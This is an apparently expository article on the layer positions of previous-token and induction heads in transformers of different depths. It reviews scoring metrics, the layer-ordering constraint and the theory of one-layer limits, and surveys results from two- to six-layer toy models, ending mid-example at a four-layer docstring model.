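# Where previous-token heads and induction heads sit in transformers of different sizes

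## The two kinds of head and three ways their positions could scale

Previous-token heads and induction heads are two kinds of attention head in transformers. Together, they let a model repeat a pattern from earlier in the same text. If an unusual surname followed "Marisol" earlier, they make the model more likely to predict that surname when "Marisol" appears again, even if the full name never appeared in its training data. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the mechanism and coined the term "induction head" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied models of at most two layers. Full-size models are far deeper, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. In deeper models, the two kinds of head might stay in the first few layers, move to later layers in proportion to the model's depth, or spread over more of the layers. Which of these we find depends partly on how we count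 layers and which heads we include.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer normally has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that run in parallel. For every position in the text, each head assigns weights to that position and each earlier one, gathers information in those proportions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the heads carry information between positions, so copying from earlier text depends on them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher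 a token's logit, the more likely the model is to predict it as the next token.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than replace it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that layer $\ell$ receives at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{before}\ \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token itself, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its position (in models that have one, such as OpenAI's GPT-2), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever an earlier head or MLP $c$ added there. Because the terms pile up, a head in layer 20 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, with no relay in between. A circuit of two heads therefore needs them in the right order but not in neighbouring layers, and this slack leaves room for different placements.

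### How the pair copies a token

An attention head derives three vectors from the residual stream: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can read from. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query matches the key:

$$a_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw matches into positive weights that sum to 1. The value is the information the head carries over.

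Suppose the text so far is A B C A, with a special start token at position 0 and the first A at position 1. At every position, a previous-token head in an early layer gives most of its attention weight to the position just before. At position 2, it copies information about A into the residual stream, which then encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. Likewise, position 3 encodes C and the B before it, and position 4 encodes A and the C before it.

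An induction head in a later layer forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from the previous-token head's output. The key at position 2 carries A, so it matches. The key at position 1 carries the start token, even though the token there is A, and the key at position 3 carries B, so neither matches. Most of the attention weight therefore goes to position 2. The head copies B from there to position 4 and raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys are shifted one token back, so a head searching for the current token attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. They call this kind of link, in which one head's output becomes part of a later head's key, K-composition.

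These steps don't depend on what A and B are, so the circuit works on names and strings the model has never seen. When there is no earlier A, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes little. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head because all heads in an ordinary attention layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

Real models have more than one head of each kind. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer models on a matching task and found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads, with many-to-many connections between them. The position of "the pair" therefore means the positions of two groups of heads, each of which can have a centre and a range.

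### Two scores

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

To build the test sequence, one draws $N$ tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ at random from the vocabulary, puts a start token in front, and writes the block twice. Token $r_i$ then sits at position $i$ and again at position $N+i$. At the second $r_i$, an ideal induction head gives all its weight to position $i+1$. The prefix-matching score, also known as the induction score, is the average weight that a head $h$ actually gives to that position:

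$$\mathrm{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} a^{h}_{N+i,\;i+1}$$

*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses this form with $N = 50$ and averages over 40 sequences. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spread its weight evenly would score little more than 0.01. Olsson and colleagues use four copies of a 25-token block and leave out the most and least common tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) also draws the tokens of a block without replacement, so that an accidental repeat within the block can't create a second match.

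In ordinary prose, a head could attend to an earlier word merely because that word often follows the current one. Olsson and colleagues used random sequences to exclude such heads, since a random token's successor can be predicted only from the earlier copy. But a test on random tokens detects only literal matching. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text and found some that match loosely, for instance between a word and its translation or between rhyming sounds. A score that compares tokens literally misses this behaviour even on ordinary text.

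For previous-token heads the corresponding measure is simpler. On a text of $T$ tokens at positions 0 to $T-1$, the previous-token score is the average weight on the position one step back:

$$\mathrm{PT}(h) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} a^{h}_{t,\;t-1}$$

Olsson and colleagues compute the prefix-matching score on ordinary training text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, uses 100 random tokens followed by a copy of them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and scores only the last position, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. The definitions also differ. The 2024 paper describes prefix matching as attention from the second A to the first A, which is one position before the token that an induction head copies.

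Both formulas measure only where a head attends. In models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score, so they don't meet the full definition of an induction head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that a high prefix-matching score is still enough to identify induction heads. A map based on that score alone shows where prefix matching happens, and may include a few heads that don't copy.

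### Layer index and relative depth

The layer index is a layer's number, counting from 0. A 12-layer model has layers 0 to 11, and L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4. Not all papers count this way. Singh and colleagues place the previous-token head in Layer 1 and the induction head in Layer 2, while a replication by Redwood Research, which Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper, puts the same arrangement in layers 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues use both "first layer" and "layer 0" for the bottom layer. These differences cause no confusion in a two-layer model, but in a larger model "layer 5" could mean either the fifth or the sixth layer.

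To compare models of unequal height one can divide by the height. For layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the relative depth is

$$d_\ell = \frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

so that the first layer has depth 0 and the last has depth 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read bar charts, uses this definition and cautions that two layers at the same relative depth need not perform the same computation. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), on video transformers, divides by $L$ instead. At the last layer, counting from 0, the two conventions differ by 0.08 in a 12-layer model and by 0.03 in a 32-layer one. Since the gap shrinks as models deepen, mixing the conventions can create a small trend that is not there.

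### Three predictions

The fixed-layer hypothesis is that heads of a given kind stay at the same layer index as models get deeper. We would expect this if training puts the copying circuit in about the lowest layers it can occupy and any extra layers come after it. The relative-depth hypothesis is that the heads stay at the same fraction of the model's depth. This would happen if a deeper model went through the same stages as a shallow one but spread each stage over more layers.

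A head in layer 4 of a 12-layer model has relative depth 4/11, or 0.36. For a 32-layer model, the fixed-layer hypothesis predicts that the head will again be in layer 4, at relative depth 4/31, or 0.13. The relative-depth hypothesis predicts 0.36 × 31, or about layer 11.

| Layers in the model | Fixed-layer prediction (relative depth) | Relative-depth prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | layer 4 (0.36) | layer 4 |
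| 24 | layer 4 (0.17) | layer 8 |
| 32 | layer 4 (0.13) | layer 11 |
| 48 | layer 4 (0.09) | layer 17 |

A useful test needs models of very different depths. Between 12 and 16 layers, the two predictions differ by about one layer, which is too little to distinguish them.

Under the spreading hypothesis, the lowest and highest layers with heads of a given kind move apart as models deepen. This can hold together with either of the other two hypotheses. Suppose that the induction heads of a 12-layer model lie in layers 4 to 6. A 32-layer model might keep its strongest induction heads in those layers and have weaker ones up to layer 20, which would fit both the fixed-layer and the spreading hypotheses. If every head kept its relative depth instead, the band would widen from three layers to seven (layers 11 to 17), but it would still span a little under a fifth of the distance from the first layer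 to the last. Because the relative-depth hypothesis already implies this widening, the spreading hypothesis adds to it only if the band takes up a growing share of that distance.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows one way spreading can happen. It describes a model grown from four layers by duplicating its layers during training. The model's strong induction heads recurred at multiples of four layers, from early layers into later ones.

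The choice of summary statistic also affects which hypothesis a set of measurements supports. For example, extra heads in higher layers can raise the average layer while the strongest head stays where it was.

### Which heads count

Scores form a continuum, so every study needs a selection rule to decide which heads count as induction heads. The rule may include all heads above some score, a fixed number of the top-scoring heads, or a fixed top percentage of all heads.

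The number of heads that count as induction heads depends on the threshold. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, expresses a head's attention to the induction target as a multiple of what it would be if attention were spread evenly. In Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, 3 heads pass at 50 times the even share, 6 at 30 times and 11 at 10 times. On Xu's 256-token test sequences, 50 times the even share is a weight of about 0.2. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* uses a threshold score of 0.3, which about 3 per cent of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B reach. The same threshold may also not be comparable across models, since Olsson and colleagues found a sharper distribution of scores in their small models than in their large ones.

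Five heads are 3.5 per cent of the 144 in GPT-2 small but only 0.5 per cent of the 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B, so selecting the five highest-scoring heads may catch most heads of a given kind in the small model but only the strongest few in the large one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead take the top 2 per cent, or about 3 heads in GPT-2 small and about 20 in Pythia-2.8B.

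That difference can look like spreading, because a larger set of heads tends to cover more layers. On average, $n$ heads scattered at random over the whole height would span about $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of it, which is half the height for 3 heads and nine-tenths for 20. Evidence for spreading is therefore stronger if it holds when the sets compared are the same size, although equal-sized sets can leave out a broad population of slightly weaker heads in the bigger model.

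The choice of rule also changes the labels of individual heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* names L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9 as induction heads of GPT-2 small because of their role in one sentence-completion task, though it calls L5H8 and L5H9 "fuzzy". *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) revised the labels by taking the ten highest-scoring heads, which kept only L5H5 and L6H9 of the four.

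### Depth and parameter count

All three hypotheses are about the number of layers, but people usually rank models by parameter count, the number of adjustable weights. A model can gain parameters by becoming wider instead of deeper. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, while Pythia-1B, with more than twice the parameters, has 16. Pythia-1B also has fewer heads in total (128, compared with 384), and each is wider, as the figures in Yin and Steinhardt show. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.6 billion parameters, while Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers. A plot of head position against parameter count would therefore not order these models by depth.

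Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers and 1,024 heads, so depth cannot explain any difference between them in where the two kinds of head sit. But in the larger models that Olsson and colleagues examined, which have from 4 to 40 layers, the residual stream widens by 128 dimensions with every added layer, so comparisons within that series cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of width.

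## What the mechanism requires of layer order

The copying circuit's only firm requirement about layers is that a previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than any induction head that reads its output. The mechanism doesn't determine whether the pair should be near the bottom or the top of a model, and any reasons for expecting either are conjectures.

### Why one head cannot do induction

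In the first layer, the attention score between the current position and an earlier one depends only on the two tokens and their positions. An induction head has to check the token just before the earlier position, which does not affect that score.

Take the texts A B D C A and D B A C A. Both end in A, and both have B at position 2 and C at position 4. In the first text B followed the earlier A, so an induction head should attend to B. In the second it should attend to C. If $s$ stands for the match between query and key, the softmax fixes the ratio of the two weights:

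$$\frac{a_{5,2}}{a_{5,4}} = \exp\big(s(A_5, B_2) - s(A_5, C_4)\big)$$

Every quantity on the right is the same in both texts. A first-layer head that prefers B to C in one text must therefore also prefer B in the other, where that preference is wrong. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, noting that B and the second A start with no information in common, so something must first bring A's identity to B.

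One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, about 10 of the 12 heads copied tokens, and what they copied depended on which tokens generally tend to follow which. After the fragment "R", some heads attend back to "Ralph" and predict "alph". This method can't work for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training.

### The K-composition term

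Suppose a previous-token head in an earlier layer puts all its weight one step back. It reads the vector $e_{j-1}$ of the previous token, multiplies it by a matrix $W_{OV}$ (its value and output matrices combined) and adds the result to position $j$. Leaving out positions, normalisation and everything other components add, the residual stream there becomes

$$x_j = e_j + W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$$

A later head compares positions $t$ and $j$ through $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines its query and key matrices. Substituting for $x_t$ and $x_j$ gives four terms:

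$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \underbrace{e_t^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{tokens alone}} + \underbrace{e_t^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{e_{t-1}^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{e_{t-1}^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}}_{\text{both}}$$

A first-layer head has only the first term. The second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$, as induction requires. If this term dominates, and if $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ gives high values when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy. In the third and fourth terms, the earlier head has changed the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition.

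The second term is $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. The identity $\mathrm{Id}$ means that no information has moved between positions on the query side, $A^{h_{-1}}$ is the attention pattern that moves information forward one position on the key side, and $W$ compares the two sides. In the paper's two-layer model, the eigenvalues of $W$ for the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive, as one would expect of a matrix that matches tokens with themselves.

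### The ordering constraint

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the K-composition term exists only if the previous-token head's layer $p$ comes before the induction head's layer $q$ ($p < q$).

In a model with $L$ layers, the induction head can therefore be in any layer from 1 to $L-1$, and the previous-token head that feeds it in any layer from 0 to $L-2$. This allows $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of layers, or 66 in a 12-layer model and 1,128 in a 48-layer one. The fixed-layer, relative-depth and spreading hypotheses are all compatible with the rule. The rule applies only to connected heads, so a previous-token head in layer 20 doesn't conflict with an induction head in layer 5, which must get its input from somewhere else.

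The rule sets no maximum distance between the two heads either. Elhage and colleagues suspect that space in the residual stream is scarce, because halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information from the stream by reading it and writing its negative. If the two heads were far apart, the first head's output would occupy some of that space for many layers, which may favour short gaps.

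### How large a single layer would have to be

The argument about A B D C A concerns one head. A whole layer has many heads and an MLP after them, and if it were wide enough it could gather the entire context at the last position and leave the search to the MLP. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how the cost of any such solution grows. Their task asks, at every position, for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves it for all sequences of length $n$, then

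$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c > 0$. This holds with only three symbols in the vocabulary, for any encoding of position and for any processing of each position after the attention step.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it needs at least $k$ bits. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, zeros before the others and another question mark at the end. The correct output at the end is the bit that followed the first question mark, so a transformer that does induction outputs the bit Bob wants.

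Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence. Since every weight depends only on the final question mark and one other token, Alice and Bob can each compute part of the average. Alice sends Bob a summary of her part, which takes about $mp$ bits per head and $hmp$ bits in total. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, her message would be shorter than the minimum length required.

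Two layers avoid this requirement. Sanford and colleagues note that when the vocabulary has at most $n$ symbols, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, with precision growing only as $\log n$.

The theorem describes how $hmp$ must grow with context length, and it doesn't rule out one-layer induction at the sizes people train. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, or 18 times the context length, while $c$ in the proof is below 1. The bound therefore can't by itself explain why their one-layer models formed no induction heads. More likely, the brute-force solution is hard to reach by training or takes more capacity than it's worth.

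### Longer matches without more layers

If two layers are the minimum, one might expect harder versions of the task to need more, and so to push induction heads upward. Theorists have tested this idea on Markov data, in which the next symbol depends only on the last $k$ symbols. A good predictor looks for earlier places where the same $k$ symbols occurred and counts what came next:

$$\hat{P}_k(x) = \frac{\text{number of earlier matches followed by } x}{\text{number of earlier matches}}$$

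For $k = 1$, this is ordinary induction, averaged over all earlier copies of the current token. Larger values of $k$ require an induction head that matches longer stretches of text.

*Transformers on Markov data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives three constructions. With two layers, $k$ heads in the first layer can each fetch the token a different number of steps back. With one head per layer and no MLPs, each layer can double the number of tokens a position has information about, so the number of layers grows as $\log k$. With MLPs and layer normalisation (a rescaling step in standard transformers), three layers of one head each are enough for any $k$.

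The third construction packs the last $k$ tokens into one vector by adding their token vectors with weights that double at each step, as in a binary number, so different histories give different sums. The first layer computes the sum for the $k$ tokens ending at each position, the second computes it for the $k$ tokens before that position, and the third finds positions where the two sums match. Normalisation gives the vectors equal length, so the match is strongest when the histories are identical.

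*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the three layers to two. Two heads in the first layer can compute the two sums in parallel, and another construction uses only one head per layer. For both the two-layer and three-layer versions, roughly $\log T + k$ bits of precision per parameter are enough for a sequence of length $T$. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a single layer can get the counts for $k = 3$ nearly right only if the number of heads or the embedding dimension grows almost in proportion to $T$, a limit similar to that of Sanford and colleagues.

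These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. However, Rajaraman and colleagues also trained small models, and found that two layers with one head each learned processes of order 4 and three layers learned order 8. For exact matching, the circuit needs no more layers when the model is deeper or the matched stretch is longer, so the task does not require an induction head to sit as late as layer 20.

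A previous-token head needs no earlier layer to prepare its input, so it can always sit in layer 0. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows that for plain induction the first layer can use position alone and the second content alone. Muşat and colleagues found the same division in the weights of a small trained model.

### Smeared keys

The need for two layers comes from the standard design, in which a key depends only on the residual stream at its own position. Olsson and colleagues changed this with what they call smeared keys. In their modified models, each head $h$ mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

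$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the learned parameter $\alpha^h$ to a fraction between 0 and 1. When this fraction is near 0, the head compares the current token with the token before position $j$, so a single layer can do induction without the extra head that K-composition uses.

With smeared keys, one-layer models gained the ability to use earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models lacked, and two-layer models gained it earlier in training. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proves a related result for a design that shifts both keys and values, in which one layer with one head can represent induction. The ordering rule therefore requires only that the key carry information about the previous token before the induction head reads it. Olsson and colleagues built smeared-key models with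 only one or two layers, so their results don't show where induction heads would form in a deep model that didn't need previous-token heads.

### Matching through position

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use position vectors in the residual stream instead of a previous-token head. In the text A B C A, a head in an earlier layer attends from position 4 to the first A and copies over the vector for position 1. The induction head turns this vector into a query for position 2 and so attends to B. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the induction head's query rather than its key.

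The order of layers still matters, since one head must find the earlier A before the other can attend to the token after it. But the first head attends to copies of the current token and would get a low previous-token score. In GPT-2, a search for previous-token heads may therefore miss part of the mechanism. Models with rotary position encoding cannot use this method, because they apply position inside the attention step and leave no position information in the residual stream.

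Position can also produce a false positive. In a test sequence made of two identical blocks of $N$ random tokens, the correct target is always $N-1$ positions back. A head that always attended that far back, which it could do even in layer 0, would have a perfect prefix-matching score without matching anything. Varying the block length exposes such a head.

### Conjectures about early and late placement

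Olsson, Elhage and their colleagues made observations relevant to why these heads might form in some layers rather than others during training, but they tested none of the explanations below.

One conjecture is that induction heads form in early layers because all later layers can then use what they copy. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in layer 7 that also matched words across English, French and German. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, and they guessed that later layers process its output further. If the conjecture is right, the previous-token head and induction head should stay in the lowest layers where the mechanism can work, as the fixed-layer hypothesis predicts.

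One argument for late placement is that a copied token is already a prediction, which a head near the top can pass straight to the output. Heads placed for this reason would stay the same number of layers from the last layer as models get deeper, a pattern that none of the three hypotheses describes. A head in layer 9 of a 12-layer model would correspond to one in layer 45 of a 48-layer model, and its relative depth would rise from 0.82 to 0.96. The argument is weak, however, because the residual stream also carries an early head's output directly to the end.

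A better case for later layers is that tokens are often fragments of words, so a head that matches whole words or meanings has to come after the layers that assemble them. Olsson and colleagues similarly propose that induction heads match abstractly by reading representations that earlier layers have built, such as ones that place an English word and its French translation close together. If this assembly takes a fixed number of layers, induction heads should keep the same layer index in deeper models, but if deeper models spread the work over more layers, the heads should keep the same relative depth. Some of the assembly may finish very early, since Elhage and colleagues mention neurons that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings about 5 per cent of the way up, which would be layer 2 of a 40-layer model.

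By the same reasoning, induction heads could spread over more layers as models get deeper. Literal matching can begin in layer 1, but matching on words, phrases or meanings becomes possible only in higher layers. Deeper models might build more of these levels and form induction heads at each, with the literal ones lowest. Olsson and colleagues' examples don't follow that order. Their example of a literal copying head was in layer 21, well above their translation head in layer 7. They picked both heads as illustrations, though, so the two don't establish where each type usually sits.

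## Toy models with two to six layers

The copying circuit needs at least two layers, and researchers have trained many two-layer models, some on ordinary text and others on artificial tasks. In all those described below, the previous-token heads are in layer 0 and the induction heads are in layer 1, as the ordering rule requires. These models therefore mainly test whether the standard account of the circuit is accurate. The first evidence about placement comes from models with three to six layers.

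### Two-layer models trained on text

Researchers first described induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. One head in layer 0 of this model attends mainly to the previous token, and more weakly to the current token and the token two positions back. Several induction heads in layer 1 build their keys from that head's output. After fixing a bug in their code, the researchers found that two of these induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

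Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the same layout in the replication that accompanies the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood's two-layer models often had just one head of each kind. To test whether the heads do what their names suggest, the team replaced a head's learned attention with an idealised pattern and measured the loss, which is the model's prediction error. The share of the head's contribution that the idealised pattern recovers is

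$$\frac{\text{loss without the head} - \text{loss with the idealised pattern}}{\text{loss without the head} - \text{original loss}}$$

For the previous-token head, an idealised pattern that attended only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to the token after an exact earlier match, and to the first token of the text, recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered a further 10 per cent. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from something other than literal matching on one or two tokens.

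A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, gave a less clear result. It replaces every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. Researchers applied it to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, in which L0H0 is the previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 are the induction heads. They looked only at tokens after which induction tends to help. Running both induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213.

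In the standard account, the induction heads take their keys from the previous-token head and their queries and values directly from the token vectors. Cutting off all other inputs recovered only 35 per cent of the difference. When the researchers tested each claim separately, they recovered 90 per cent for values, 79 per cent for keys and 51 per cent for queries. The figure for queries was lowest partly because three other heads in layer 0 attend mostly to copies of the current token, and so transform its vector before it reaches layer 1. A revised account included these heads and let keys and queries draw on the last three positions. It recovered 86 per cent, and 89 per cent once it also allowed for places where L0H0 behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an".

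The 99 per cent and 35 per cent figures are compatible because Redwood's replication changed only one head's attention pattern, while causal scrubbing cut the induction heads off from everything else in layer 0. In a two-layer model, those other inputs all come from the same layer as the previous-token head. In a deeper model they could come from several layers, so there may be no single layer gap between an induction head and "its" previous-token head.

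Other two-layer models have similar heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies one with 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. Its previous-token heads are L0H1 and L0H4, its induction heads are L1H6 and L1H7, and L0H5 attends to the current token. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that previous-token heads in a model of this type develop one training stage before induction heads. They may therefore help predict text even before any induction head uses their output. If so, a deeper model could develop previous-token heads in places that have nothing to do with induction.

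*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* shows how much a trained previous-token head relies on position in a public two-layer model from TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers. When the model receives position vectors without token vectors, head L0H3 puts nearly all its attention on the previous position. When it receives both, the head divides most of its attention between the previous token and the start token, with about 0.07 of the total going to each of the current token and the token two positions back. Another head in layer 0 attends mostly two positions back and could supply the kind of longer match that Scherlis reported.

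### Two-layer models trained on artificial tasks

Artificial tasks let researchers isolate matching and copying. Singh and colleagues showed their models two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one character and asked for its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the models could not memorise them.

All eight heads in layer 1 came to behave somewhat like induction heads. The strongest could reach 98 per cent accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven together did about as well without it. The three previous-token heads in layer 0 were also partly redundant, since any one of them was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. To check that layer 0 wasn't solving the task by itself, Singh and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the output while preserving what layer 1 read from it, and accuracy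 fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent.

They also trained versions in which only one layer-1 head was active. Each head learned the task on its own, though some took longer. The random starting weights may therefore largely determine which head becomes the strongest, while the two-layer design determines its layer. We shouldn't expect head numbers to match between training runs, so we have to compare models by layer.

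The layout also stays the same when models match a longer stretch of text. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares trained two-layer models with a hand-built circuit in which one layer-0 head copies from one position back and another from two back. Although training could change every weight, the models learned nearly the same two heads and did the matching in layer 1. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measures the average attention that a whole layer pays to the previous item in a sequence. This average is appreciably above zero only in the first attention layer, and the induction head forms in the second.

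The same division appears in small versions of modern designs. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained models in the style of GPT-2 and of Meta's Llama 3, with nine heads per layer and an MLP after each attention layer. Their task uses random vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_T$ instead of words. The last vector the model sees is a query $q$, which resembles one earlier vector at a random position $t_0$. The model must output a transformed version of the vector that came next:

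$$q = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\, e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ sets how closely the query resembles its match, $W_V$ is a fixed matrix, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. Every vector is freshly drawn, so models have no common pairs to memorise. In a two-layer Llama-style model, no head had a notable previous-token or induction score after 120 training steps. By step 200 the loss had dropped, the heads in layer 0 had high previous-token scores, and the heads in layer 1 had high induction scores. One-layer models never solved the task.

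### Why two layers cannot separate the hypotheses

In a two-layer model, layer 1 is both the second layer and the last, at relative depth 1. An induction head there therefore can't show whether induction heads stay in layer 1 or in the last layer as models get deeper. It also can't show whether they spread across layers, because a two-layer model has only one layer they can occupy. More replications with two layers make us more confident in the mechanism but can't help us answer these questions.

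Layer 0 has relative depth 0 however many layers a model has. So if a two-layer model has a previous-token head in layer 0, the fixed-layer and relative-depth hypotheses both predict that deeper models will have theirs in layer 0 too. If deeper models have previous-token heads in higher layers, neither hypothesis can be extended from the two-layer case without changes.

A series of models that differ only in depth would be a better test. Gonon and colleagues trained one, with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, and found that all of them formed the circuit. But for each model they report only the highest score of any head, not the layer that head is in. They do say that previous-token heads always came in an earlier layer than induction heads. They also say that the two must be in consecutive layers, which is stricter than the mechanism requires.

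### Three to six layers

Olsson and colleagues plotted every head's prefix-matching score against its layer in twelve small models, one attention-only and one with MLPs at each size from one to six layers. In the attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more in the second-to-last layer. The table compares these results with what the two hypotheses predict if we start from layer 1 of a two-layer model.

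| Layers in the model | Fixed-layer prediction | Relative-depth prediction | Attention-only models | Models with MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 1 | layer 1 | layer 1 | layer 1 |
| 3 | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 2 | not stated |
| 4 | layer 1 | layer 3 | layer 3 | not stated |
| 5 | layer 1 | layer 4 | layer 4 | more in layer 3 |
| 6 | layer 1 | layer 5 | layer 5 | more in layer 4 |

The fixed-layer prediction fails in both families. The attention-only results fit the relative-depth prediction exactly, but they fit equally well with a rule that induction heads stay a fixed number of layers from the top. The models with MLPs don't distinguish these two rules either, because the second-to-last layer is at relative depth 0.75 in a five-layer model and 0.80 in a six-layer one, a difference too small to interpret. Larger models could distinguish them, but in the 24- and 40-layer models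 that Olsson and colleagues examined, most induction heads are in the first half of the layers, which neither rule would predict from the small models' results.

Olsson and colleagues do not explain why induction heads form in such late layers of the attention-only models. Late heads have no more direct a route to the output than early ones, so a likelier reason is that they get better inputs from the layers below. In models with MLPs, the shift to the second-to-last layer might happen because the heads then have a full layer above them to process what they copied. Nobody has tested either idea on these models.

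The results also don't show which layers contain the previous-token heads. For the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues compared each head's prefix-matching score with a measure computed from the weights. This measure is how strongly the head's keys match tokens through every earlier head, with more weight given to earlier heads that attend to the previous token. The two measures agreed well, which supports the view that these induction heads rely on previous-token heads. But the weight-based measure adds up all earlier layers, so it could be the same whether a head in layer 5 received its input from layer 0 or layer 4.

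Some tasks related to induction need a third layer. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the next token depends on the token one, two or three places back, and the model has to infer the distance from the sequence. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tried, up to three in each layer. Three-layer models succeeded, and more layers did not improve performance. Tasks like this could explain matching and copying a layer or so above layer 1, but not induction heads in layer 5.

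### A four-layer model with a head that does both jobs

A closer study of one four-layer attention-only model, trained on ordinary text and Python code, shows how hard it can be to give a head a single label. Researchers examined how the model predicts the names of a function's arguments in a docstring, the comment that describes what the function does. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already described "load" and "size". Each description starts with the word "param", so after the next "param" the model should predict "files".

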